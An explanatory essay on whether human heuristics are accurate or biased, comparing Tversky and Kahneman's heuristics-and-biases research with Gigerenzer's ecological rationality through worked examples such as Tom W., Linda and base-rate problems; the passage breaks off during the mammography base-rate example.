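# Heuristics in human judgement: are they accurate or biased?

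## What is a heuristic, and what would make one accurate or biased?

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making judgements using only part of the available information. People rely on such rules when they guess how far away a hill is, which of two cities has more inhabitants, or what a stranger does for a living. Psychologists in the tradition that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s see heuristics mainly as a source of errors in predictable directions. Those in the tradition that Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues began in the 1990s see them as good tools because, in the right surroundings, a simple rule predicts as well as an elaborate calculation, and sometimes better.

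Both sides of the debate accept that heuristics are useful but sometimes fail. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described heuristics as "quite useful" in general before listing the errors they lead to. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, asked in which environments a simple rule beats a complex method and in which it does not. The two sides disagree about what should count as a failure, and about how much we can infer from failures in the laboratory about judgement outside it.

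### Cues and criteria

Tversky and Kahneman introduced their subject with an example about judging distance by sight. The more sharply people see an object, the closer it appears to them. Distance is the criterion, the true quantity people are trying to judge. Sharpness is a cue, a piece of information that may indicate the criterion. The rule has some merit, because within any one scene distant objects look hazier than near ones. But it also leads to errors in a predictable direction. People overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is clear.

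How good a cue is can be put into a number. Gigerenzer and colleagues have mostly studied comparisons, such as which of two cities has the larger population, and one of their cues was whether a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is the share of correct inferences among all the inferences that the cue allows:

cue validity = correct inferences using the cue ÷ possible inferences using the cue

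If the three largest and the seventh largest of ten cities have a top-league team, the cue allows an inference in 4 × 6 = 24 of the 45 possible pairs, those where one city has a team and the other has none. Guessing that the city with the team is larger is right in 21 of these pairs and wrong in the three that match the seventh city with the fourth, fifth or sixth. The cue's validity is therefore 21/24, or about 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The cue doesn't help with the remaining 21 pairs, so a cue can have high validity and still not apply to many cases. Validity also depends on the set of cases, and the same cue's validity could be much lower for a different ten cities.

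### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Other judgements concern a single case, and these also depend on the base rate, which is how common something is in the population before anyone knows anything about the individual case. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman, a former neighbour describes Steve as shy, helpful and tidy, with a passion for detail, and the question is whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Most people find the description a good match for a librarian, but there are many more farmers than librarians, and this is also relevant to the answer.

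To call an answer to this question wrong, one needs a norm, meaning a standard against which a judgement is right or wrong. Tversky and Kahneman took theirs from probability theory. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine a base rate with evidence about the individual, and it is simplest in the form of odds. Write L for "librarian", F for "farmer" and D for "fits the description". Then

P(L given D) / P(F given D) = [P(L) / P(F)] × [P(D given L) / P(D given F)]

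The left side is the odds that Steve is a librarian, given the description. The first bracket is the odds from the base rates alone. The second compares how often the description fits a librarian with how often it fits a farmer.

Tversky and Kahneman gave no figures for the two occupations, so suppose that there are 20 farmers for each librarian and that the description is 5 times as common among librarians. The odds for librarian are then (1/20) × 5, or 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. Counting people gives the same result. If the description fits half of 100 librarians and a tenth of 2,000 farmers, it fits 50 librarians and 200 farmers, and 50 out of 250 is 20 percent.

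The description raises the probability that Steve works in a library from just under 5 percent to 20 percent, but it is not strong enough evidence to outweigh the number of farmers. Someone who went by the description alone would give odds of 5 to 1 and be about 83 percent sure that Steve works in a library.

The calculation assumes that Steve was drawn at random from all farmers and librarians. If the neighbour had been speaking at a librarians' conference, the ratio of 20 to 1 would be the wrong starting point. One of the critics' main questions was whether participants in experiments have reason to assume a random draw.

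### Coherence and correspondence

Bayes' rule requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. Anyone who accepts odds of 1 to 20 that Steve is a librarian before reading his description, and accepts that the description is 5 times as common among librarians as among farmers, must accept odds of 5 to 20 afterwards. The rule doesn't guarantee that the starting numbers are true. If the country actually had 200 farmers for each librarian, the reasoning would still be valid, but odds of 5 to 20 would be too high.

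The psychologist Kenneth Hammond gave the two standards the names still used in the field, coherence and correspondence. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) describes coherence criteria as based on logic or some other formal model, and correspondence criteria as concerned with accuracy in predicting or judging real events. A judgement can meet one standard and fail the other. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain and a 40 percent chance of no rain is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100. If it rains, that forecaster has still given better guidance than a colleague who coherently gave a 10 percent chance of rain and a 90 percent chance of no rain.

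Tversky and Kahneman looked at more than coherence, though critics often describe them as judging by coherence alone. Their 1974 article gives the example of a gambler who thinks tails more likely after every run of heads. They wrote that this gambler's probabilities could be perfectly consistent with one another, but that consistency is not enough, because the probabilities conflict with the common knowledge that earlier tosses don't affect the next one. They also looked at calibration, which is a correspondence test: among the events to which a well-calibrated judge gives a 90 percent chance, about 90 percent happen. Still, most of the famous experiments in their tradition compared answers with a rule of probability or logic, whereas Gigerenzer's group mostly counted correct predictions about real things such as cities and schools. This difference in standards explains part of the gap between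 the two groups' pictures of human judgement.

Correspondence can also be measured in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of credit-card transactions, fewer than 3 percent of which are fraudulent. A method that labels every transaction legitimate is then right more than 97 percent of the time but detects no fraud. Whether that counts as accurate depends on what the judgement is for and which mistakes are worse.

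### Two meanings of "bias"

In psychology, a bias is a fault. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, defines it as a systematic discrepancy between the average judgement of a person or group and "a true value or norm". This definition covers both standards. People who overestimate distances in fog are biased relative to a true value, and people who neglect the farmers are biased relative to a norm, Bayes' rule. Mistakes that scatter evenly on both sides of the truth are not systematic, so they are not a bias in this sense, however large they are.

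Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many samples of data. Suppose someone wants to estimate a new restaurant's long-run rating from its first five reviews. The plain average of the five has no statistical bias, because it would be right on average over many possible sets of five reviews, though any one set may mislead badly. Another method is to move that average halfway towards the typical rating for restaurants in the town. This method is biased for an unusually good or bad restaurant, because its estimates are off on average. But they vary less from one set of reviews to the next (statisticians say the method has lower variance), so with only five reviews they may well be closer to the truth.

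The subtitle of Gigerenzer and Brighton's article, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*, would contradict itself if "biased" had its psychological sense. In the statistical sense, the claim is testable. A rule that leaves out information may make smaller errors overall because it reacts less to chance features of a small sample. Hertwig and Pachur (2015), who come from Gigerenzer's side of the debate, state in *Heuristics, History of* that this bias is not the kind that research on heuristics and biases documented. One can therefore accept both that simple rules benefit from statistical bias and that people neglect base rates.

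Much of the dispute comes from this double meaning of "bias", though opinions differ on how much. Kahneman and Tversky, in a rare reply to Gigerenzer in 1996, maintained that the dispute was merely terminological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that there is a substantive disagreement, which loose use of "bias" and "rationality" has obscured. The second view seems more accurate, because once "bias" is clearly defined, both schools agree that heuristics are biased but still disagree about whether that is a sign of irrationality and which norm should decide.

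### The word before 1974

The word "heuristic" had a favourable sense for most of its history. It comes from the Greek *heuriskein*, to find out or discover. As Hertwig and Pachur recount, philosophers and mathematicians turned to rules of discovery when working through every possible combination proved hopeless. The mathematician George Pólya made the idea widely known with *How to Solve It* (1945). His rules were suggestions such as finding an analogous problem, or breaking a problem into parts and recombining them in a new way. He considered heuristics indispensable for finding a proof, but thought checking its validity required analysis.

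Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, applied the idea to everyday decisions in the 1950s. Economists at the time assumed an agent who knows all the options, foresees their consequences and picks the best. Simon wanted to replace this agent with one who has the information and computing power that living beings have in their environments, an approach called bounded rationality. In chess, one of his examples, an optimal way to play exists in theory, but finding it by the textbook method would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

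Simon's best-known heuristic is satisficing, a Northumbrian word for "satisfying". A person who meets options one after another sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, may accept the first offer at or above a chosen price, and may lower that price if months pass without one. The seller doesn't need to know what all the offers would have been.

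Simon's writings gave both later traditions something to build on. In 1957 he wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", which makes a heuristic a second-best solution for limited minds. By 1990 he was comparing rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the actor's computing abilities and the structure of the task. On this view, one cannot judge a heuristic without looking at the environment in which it is used.

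Meanwhile psychologists had begun to test how well people handle probability, and their early conclusions were favourable. Gigerenzer (2024), who describes himself as a contestant in the debate, recounts in *The rationality wars* that Peterson and Beach published a review of 110 articles in 1967 and concluded that the laws of statistics were "a good first approximation for a psychological theory of inference". A year later Ward Edwards judged people to be fairly good users of Bayes' rule, but conservative ones who changed their opinions too little in light of new evidence. Participants in these studies dealt with real random devices, whereas the experiments that overturned the favourable view mostly used written problems about hypothetical cases. Researchers still disagree about how much that difference explains.

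In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the human mind is "not Bayesian at all", and their 1974 article in *Science* traced a series of errors to three heuristics: judging probability by resemblance, judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and adjusting too little from a starting number. Gigerenzer and Brighton say the word's connotation then changed. Computer scientists had valued heuristics as a way to make machines intelligent, but psychologists now used them to explain people's errors. Gigerenzer and Brighton grant that Tversky and Kahneman repeatedly called heuristics sometimes good and sometimes bad, but object that nearly every experiment aimed to catch people breaking a rule. Although it comes from rivals, the objection is sound, because such experiments can show that an error exists and its direction, but not how often the same heuristic gives the right answer in daily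 life.

The new outlook also fitted an older assumption, the accuracy-effort trade-off, which holds that people who put less effort into a judgement make a less accurate one. Even on this view, using a heuristic can be sensible if the effort saved matters more than the accuracy lost. Tversky had remarked in 1969 that a method of choice which violates a rule of consistency might prove superior once one counted the difficulty of evaluating the options. Gigerenzer's group would later dispute the assumption that saving effort always reduces accuracy.

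According to Gigerenzer's account in *The rationality wars*, two groups reinterpreted Simon's term "bounded rationality". Economists took it to mean finding the best option after allowing for the costs of search and thought, while researchers who study cognitive bias took it to mean irrationality. Gigerenzer therefore introduced the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which a person uses it.

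## Which errors did Tversky and Kahneman find, and how do their heuristics explain them?

In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman named their three heuristics representativeness, availability and anchoring. They considered them "quite useful", but gave most of the article to the "severe and systematic errors" that the heuristics sometimes cause. One reason was that errors are better evidence of how people think than correct answers, which many ways of thinking can produce. For example, people's errors about distance in haze and in clear air show that they judge distance by how sharp objects look. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, call studying errors in this way a common method in research on perception and judgement, and their experiments on probability use it.

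### Representativeness

People who use the representativeness heuristic judge how likely a person is to belong to a group by how closely the person resembles its typical member, which is much easier to assess. This often works, because the outcome that best fits the evidence is often also the most likely. But base rates, sample size and the reliability of the evidence all affect probability without affecting resemblance, so people who judge by resemblance alone neglect them.

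Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested how people use base rates when judging probabilities. They told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each, and that they would read five of these descriptions, chosen at random. They told 85 participants that the group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another 86 the reverse. Everyone read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer (or, on half of the forms, a lawyer). One description was of Jack, a careful father of four who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles and had no interest in politics.

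Nobody knows the true probability that Jack is an engineer, because nobody knows how much more often such a description fits engineers than lawyers. The design gets round this. In Bayes' rule the unknown ratio multiplies the base-rate odds, and it is the same for both groups of participants, so it cancels when one divides one group's odds by the other's:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

If participants told there were 30 engineers put a description at 50 percent, those told there were 70 should have put it at about 84 percent. The averages over all five descriptions were 50 and 55 percent. This difference was statistically significant, so participants did not ignore the base rate completely, but it was a small fraction of what Bayes' rule requires.

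The participants had understood the numbers, since they correctly answered 30 or 70 percent when asked about a man of whom they knew nothing. But one of the five descriptions was deliberately uninformative. It said that Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. The median answer for Dick was 50 percent in both groups, as one would expect if people compared him with their image of an engineer and of a lawyer and found that neither fitted better. Some may have written 50 to mean that they had no idea. Either way, an uninformative description led people to ignore a relevant number that they had used without it.

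In later experiments, people gave base rates more weight under some conditions, for example when the base rates came after the description instead of before it. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people generally underweight base rates stated in the problem but do not ignore them. This claim is weaker than the one in the 1974 article and fits the original averages of 50 and 55 percent better.

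### Samples and chance

Judging probability by resemblance also leaves out sample size. In the best-known problem, a town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. Over a year, each records the days on which more than 60 percent of the babies are boys. Tversky and Kahneman asked students which hospital recorded more such days, and reported that 21 chose the larger, 21 the smaller, and 53 said about the same. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples tend to stray further from 50 percent. It would have about 55 such days a year on average, and the larger hospital about 25.

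The 1974 figures are slightly misleading because they combine two versions of the question. *Subjective Probability* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) describes the experiment in more detail and shows that about half the students read "less than 60 percent" instead of "more", which makes the larger hospital the right answer. Only 10 of 50 students were right in the "more" version and 9 of 45 in the "less" version. That is one in five, worse than random guessing among the three answers, so the corrected count is slightly stronger evidence of the error.

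In another experiment, separate groups estimated how the average height of a sample of men, or the number of boys among newborn babies, would vary from day to day. The samples contained 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and the estimates were indistinguishable for the three sizes. People judged an average height of over six feet to be as likely among 1,000 men as among 10.

Sample size matters in the opposite direction, from sample to population, when people weigh evidence. Suppose two thirds of the balls in an urn are of one colour and one third of another, and red and white are equally likely to be the majority. One person draws 4 red balls and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the person with 4 and 1 has better evidence that the urn is mostly red, since 80 percent of that sample is red and only 60 percent of the other. But each red ball doubles the odds in favour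 of "mostly red" and each white ball halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters:

odds = 2^(red − white)

This gives 2³, or 8 to 1, for the sample of 5 and 2⁴, or 16 to 1, for the sample of 20.

In 1972, Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people generally judge by the sample proportion, using ten problems about decks of cards marked X or O, each given to a different group. In all ten, the median estimate of the probability that the sample came from the mostly-X deck was very close to the proportion of Xs in the sample. People found 5 Xs and 1 O more convincing than 40 Xs and 20 Os, which is far stronger evidence. Their answers also didn't depend on whether the decks were two-thirds or five-sixths of one kind, though for 4 Xs and 2 Os the correct odds are 4 to 1 for two-thirds and 25 to 1 for five-sixths.

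These results don't fit Ward Edwards's view that people use Bayes' rule conservatively, because conservative users would still rank the samples correctly. Tversky and Kahneman therefore remarked that people are "not Bayesian at all". Their conclusion holds best for samples that people see all at once. Several researchers had already found that when people see the draws one after another, their answers depend on the difference between the counts as well as the proportion.

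People also expect the results of chance to look random. They consider the coin tosses H-T-H-T-T-H more likely than H-H-H-T-T-T or H-H-H-H-T-H, though each has a probability of 1 in 64. Kahneman and Tversky told people that 72 families in a city had children in the order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl, and asked how many had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, but 75 of 92 people gave a number below 72, and the median estimate was 30.

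The same expectation explains the gambler's fallacy of expecting tails after a run of heads. Later results dilute an early run rather than correct it. If a roulette wheel without a zero gives ten reds in a row and then 500 reds and 500 blacks, the share of red falls from 100 percent to 50.5 percent, even though the later spins contain no surplus of black.

People expect even a small sample to resemble the population closely, a belief that Tversky and Kahneman jokingly named the "law of small numbers." They found it among experts too. They asked psychologists at professional meetings to imagine an experiment with 20 participants that had given a statistically significant result, with a test score of 2.23 where 1.96 was enough. The psychologists then estimated the probability that another 10 participants would also give a significant result, on a more lenient test that requires only 1.645.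 Their median answer was 85 percent, but the realistic figure is about 48 percent, according to Johnson-Laird (2024), in *Kahneman, Tversky, and Kahneman-Tversky*. Even if the original experiment had measured the effect exactly, halving the sample would reduce the expected score to 2.23 ÷ √2, or about 1.58, just below the required 1.645. Researchers with this belief choose samples that are too small and then trust the results too much.

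### Predictions that are too extreme

Reliability is the third thing that resemblance leaves out. The worse the evidence, the closer a prediction should stay to the average. For two quantities with a simple linear relation, the best prediction is

predicted distance from average = r × observed distance from average

where both distances are in standard deviations (a measure of spread) and r is the correlation between the two quantities. With r = 1 the prediction is as extreme as the evidence, and with r = 0 it is always the average.

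People's predictions do not shrink in this way. In one experiment, students read paragraphs about how trainee teachers performed in a single practice lesson. Some rated the quality of the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, though one lesson is weak evidence about a career. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' college grades from a test of "mental concentration", after warning them that the same person's score could change greatly with mood and sleep. These predictions were about as spread out as those of people who only had to convert one measure of grades into another. Predictions from a test of sense of humour were less extreme, though still not cautious enough. So people allowed for weak evidence when the test seemed to have little to do with academic ability,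 but not when it seemed relevant but was unreliable.

The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory. Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of over 200 candidates for officer training. They knew from research that their predictions correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the actual grades. For a candidate who impressed them two standard deviations more than average, they should therefore have predicted a grade only 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations above average. Instead, the predicted grades were as spread out as the actual ones, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

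People who don't expect regression towards the average also misinterpret it when it happens. Instructors at a flight school had noticed that trainees usually did worse after being praised for an excellent manoeuvre and better after being criticised for a bad one, and concluded that praise does harm. But an unusually good attempt is partly luck, so the next is likely to be worse whatever the instructor says. When Kahneman and Tversky put this case to psychology graduate students who had studied regression, none suggested regression as the explanation.

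### Measuring resemblance directly

We would expect all these errors if people judged by resemblance, but the errors only show what people neglect. To show what people use instead, Kahneman and Tversky had different groups rank the same outcomes by different standards, a design they later called the outcome-ranking paradigm. Their example was a graduate student called Tom W., whom a psychologist had supposedly described as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order, prone to corny puns and not much interested in other people.

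One group of 69 people, who never saw the description of Tom W., estimated the share of graduate students in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to a typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students of psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The rankings by likelihood and by similarity had a correlation of 0.97. Over 95 percent of the psychology students considered computer science likelier than humanities and education, though the first group had estimated that humanities and education had almost three times as many students.

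The correlation between likelihood and estimated base rate was −0.65, but its sign means little. Kahneman explained in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* (2003) that he and Tversky had deliberately made Tom W. resemble students in the less populated fields. Anyone who ranked by similarity would therefore go against the base rates. The important finding is that the likelihood ranking did not move towards the base rates at all.

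The psychology students relied on the description even though they did not think it was highly reliable. It came from projective tests (in which people interpret ambiguous material such as inkblots), and they estimated that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23 percent of the time. In a follow-up with five other descriptions, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that such predictions are right in about 55 percent of cases and another group 27 percent. The group told 27 percent was less confident, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. When the same people were asked about a student called Don without any description, their answers followed the base rates, with a correlation of 0.74.

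This is the best evidence for representativeness, because the result could easily have been different. But the correlations are between group averages, so individuals may have reasoned in other ways. The experimenters also chose descriptions that bring stereotypes to mind, and they expected base rates to count for more where there is no clear stereotype, as in judging who will win a fellowship.

Judging by similarity can also lead people to break a simple rule of probability, that two things can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They explained that a combination of two features can resemble a person more than one of the features does alone.

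### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. For instance, they may judge the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. This usually works because people recall examples of common things faster and better than examples of rare ones. It leads to errors when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

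Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people heard a list of well-known men and women and judged whether it had more men or more women. People wrongly thought there were more women when the women on the list were more famous, and more men when the men were more famous. In another experiment, people judged whether a consonant such as *k* or *r* is more common as the first or third letter of English words. Most chose the first, even for consonants that are more common as the third, presumably because it is much easier to search memory for words by their first letter.

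Availability also applies to things that people have to imagine. In one study, people estimated how many committees of a given size could be formed from a group of ten. There are as many committees of two as of eight, 45 of each, because choosing two members also means choosing eight non-members. The median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Small committees are easier to think up, since ten people can be split into five separate pairs but not into even two separate groups of eight. By the same reasoning, people may badly underestimate the risk of an undertaking if its dangers are hard to imagine.

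Memory can also lead people to overestimate how often two things occur together. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman showed people drawings that mental patients had supposedly made, each with a diagnosis. Afterwards, people greatly overestimated how often a diagnosis of suspiciousness had accompanied drawings of peculiar eyes. The error persisted even when the two occurred together less often than they would by chance. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people closely associate suspicion with eyes, and mistook the strength of that association for a memory of the two occurring together.

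### Anchoring

Anchoring is a way of estimating quantities in which people start from a number already at hand and adjust it, usually too little. Starting from a relevant number, such as last year's sales, is sensible, but people do much the same with irrelevant ones. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen the number 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. These answers are hard to defend as a reasonable use of information, since everyone could see that the number was random.

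The starting point for an estimate can also come from people's own calculations. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 when the same numbers appeared in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which was larger for those who started with 8 × 7 × 6.

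Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain errors about chains of events. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, instead of once from a bag that was half red. The single draw was the better bet, because 0.9⁷ is only 0.48. But they preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.52. In both cases they seem to have stayed too close to the probability of drawing red once from the same bag. For the same reason, people will be too optimistic about a plan that needs many steps to go right, and will underestimate the danger of a reactor that fails if any one of many parts fails. Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to partly explain overconfidence. People stay too close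 to their best guess, so the ranges they give contain the true value less often than they think.

### Attribute substitution and the two systems

Kahneman admitted in 2003 that the 1974 article had never defined "heuristic" and had variously called heuristics principles, processes or sources of cues. He and Shane Frederick had since proposed a definition. A person uses a heuristic when they need to assess one attribute of something (the target attribute) but instead assess a related one that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). This is called attribute substitution. In the case of Tom W., probability is the target attribute and similarity is the heuristic attribute.

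The definition applies to far more than probability. In a survey by other researchers, students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the last month. The answers had almost no correlation when the happiness question came first, but a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question did. Kahneman's explanation is that the dating question made students think about how they felt about their love lives, and they used that feeling to answer the question about life in general.

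Anchoring, one of the three heuristics of 1974, does not fit the new definition. Someone who sees the number 65 and then guesses too high is still estimating the right quantity, but high values come to mind more easily. Kahneman suggested adding people's liking or dislike of a thing to the list of general-purpose substitutes, alongside representativeness and availability.

The theory also tries to explain why people don't notice the substitution. Psychologists call fast, automatic and effortless thinking System 1, and slow, deliberate thinking that can follow rules System 2. Quick impressions come from System 1, and people can use System 2 to check and correct them. Kahneman calls such language shorthand for a hypothesis about what happens when something disrupts deliberate thought. On this account, an error requires both a wrong impression and a failure to correct it. For example, people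 who overestimate distances in fog get a wrong impression and, although they know it is foggy, fail to allow for it.

Frederick's bat-and-ball problem suggests how little people check their answers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Of 93 students at Princeton, 47 gave the wrong answer, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan. Kahneman concluded that these students had not checked their answers. He is probably right, because the check is easy, but we can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether someone skipped it or did it badly.

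Better support comes from evidence on what makes deliberate thought easier or harder. People are worse at correcting their impressions under time pressure or while doing a second mental task, and better at it if they are more intelligent or have more experience of statistical thinking. They can also correct too much. In experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer, people underestimated how common famous surnames such as Bush are in the United States, apparently because they realised that fame made the names come to mind and overcorrected for it.

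### Are the heuristics too vague?

Gerd Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, argued that words such as "representativeness" and "availability" only look like explanations. In his view, they explain too little, because nobody has specified when each heuristic operates or by what steps, and also too much, because after the fact one of them will fit almost any result. For example, one can attribute neglect of base rates to representativeness and excessive weight on base rates to anchoring on the base rate, so the heuristics don't predict which error people will make.

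Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness needs no prior definition because experimenters can measure it. Researchers who study loudness or fairness also rely on people's own understanding of these words. In the outcome-ranking design, one group ranks how similar Tom W. is to each kind of student. If people judge probability by similarity, another group's probability rankings should match. Kahneman and Tversky also compared their heuristics with the rules of Gestalt psychology, such as the rule that people see similar shapes as a group, which are useful even though they don't determine what people will see in every picture.

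The reply is convincing for Tom W., where the correlation was 0.97 and a low one would have counted against the theory. But Gigerenzer has a point that the theory doesn't settle which heuristic people will use in a new case. For example, in 1974 Tversky and Kahneman used availability to explain the results of the Chapmans' research on drawings and diagnoses. In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, they cited the same research as a demonstration of errors that representativeness causes. Both accounts are plausible, and the theory gives no way to choose between them.

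Gigerenzer answered that measurement is a fair start, but that researchers must eventually say more exactly what they are measuring. He thought an indeterminate theory may be worse for science than a wrong one, because no experiment can refute or improve it. Attribute substitution only partly meets this demand. It proposes a common process, which researchers can test for by comparing judgements of the target attribute with judgements of the proposed substitute. But Kahneman wrote that there is no finite list of substitutes, and that the theory does not specifically predict which one people will use in a given situation. Researchers have to work that out case by case, from what is likely to come to mind most easily.

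## Do the errors disappear when the questions are put differently?

Tversky and Kahneman called errors of judgement cognitive illusions, comparing them with visual illusions. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that three of the best known (conjunction errors, neglect of base rates and overconfidence) largely vanish when experimenters ask their questions differently. He proposed asking how many cases there are instead of how probable a single case is, and making sure the material is a random sample.

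Kahneman and Tversky responded in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and Gigerenzer replied in the same issue. Each side accused the other of misrepresenting its views. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that they had never thought wording was irrelevant, and that they had themselves discovered that counts reduce conjunction errors. Gigerenzer wrote that he had never claimed that counts remove every error. Experiments can answer the underlying question of whether new wording removes the tendency behind an error or only helps people catch the error before they answer.

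### Linda

The best-known conjunction error comes from the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

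Most chose the second, which breaks the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Critics dispute whether this rule applies to one particular woman, but both sides counted how often people broke it. Gigerenzer collected results for several versions of the problem, including some that the psychologist Klaus Fiedler tested in 1988.

| Question | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which statement is more probable? | 142 | 85% |
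| Rate the probability of each | 119 | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? (imaginary bet) | 60 | 56% |
| Rank the statements by probability (Fiedler) | 44 and 23 | 91% and 83% |
| How many of 100 such women? (Fiedler) | 44 | 22% |
| The same, with other group sizes (Fiedler) | 23 | 17% |

The third version tests whether people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Ruling out this reading lowered the error rate from 82 to 57 percent, so the reading explains only part of the effect.

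Asking for counts made a much bigger difference. In a 1983 study by Tversky and Kahneman, participants estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. Of those who answered in percentages, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the older men with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. Of those who answered in numbers out of 100 men, 25 percent did, and only 11 percent when the question about the older men came first. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that thinking of 100 men, rather than percentages, makes it easier to picture the older men with heart attacks as part of the larger group.

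Gigerenzer drew a bolder conclusion when errors on the Linda problem fell from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less. Frequentist statisticians apply probability to repeated events but not to single ones, and he proposed that the untrained mind makes the same distinction. He thought judging by resemblance could not explain such a large drop.

The two explanations make different predictions about people who are asked about only one of the two groups. If errors occur only in judgements about single events, these people should still give sensible counts. If counts merely make it easier to notice that one group contains the other, the error should return, because nobody can compare the two. Kahneman and Tversky therefore asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description, and to estimate how many were high-school teachers, bank tellers, or bank tellers and active feminists.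 Of these students, 36 answered all three questions, 33 were not asked about feminist bank tellers, and 31 were not asked about bank tellers.

Of the students who saw all the categories, 64 percent followed the rule that feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers. But when separate groups estimated the two numbers, the median answer was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. The students were estimating counts, so the error also occurs outside judgements about the probability of a single event.

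Gigerenzer objected that no student in the separate groups had contradicted themselves, and he thought the conjunction error consisted entirely of inconsistency within one person. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a trial can't show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. Their comparison is fair about the cause of the error. The groups differed only in the question they saw, so something in the longer description made students give higher numbers, and its resemblance to Linda is the obvious candidate. People also seldom meet a group and one of its subgroups side by side outside the laboratory, so using separate groups is probably closer to ordinary judgement.

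Availability can produce the same error, again in a question about counts. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in *-ing*, and how many have *n* as their second-last letter. The median estimate for *-ing* was nearly three times as high, though every word ending in *-ing* has *n* as its second-last letter. Gigerenzer replied that this was again no real inconsistency, because people had answered the two questions at different times, with other tasks in between. Kahneman and Tversky had also cited errors in a dice problem, because people made them even when betting. Gigerenzer pointed out that these errors largely disappeared when Fiedler asked for counts.

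The data from both sides fit one account, in which people form estimates by resemblance or ease of recall whether they answer in probabilities or in counts, and counts help them correct those estimates if they can see both groups. Kahneman and Tversky predicted this pattern before running their test, which supports the account. Gigerenzer reasonably complained that they had not explained in any detail what makes the relation between the groups noticeable, but his own distinction between single events and frequencies does not explain why the error came back.

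### Base rates and natural frequencies

Counts have more to offer with base rates, because there they also simplify the arithmetic. A standard example concerns screening for breast cancer. Of the women aged 40 who take part, 1 percent have cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80 percent chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6 percent chance. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? According to a study by David Eddy, 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer to a problem of this kind between 70 and 80 percent. Bayes' rule gives

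(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

or just under 8 percent.

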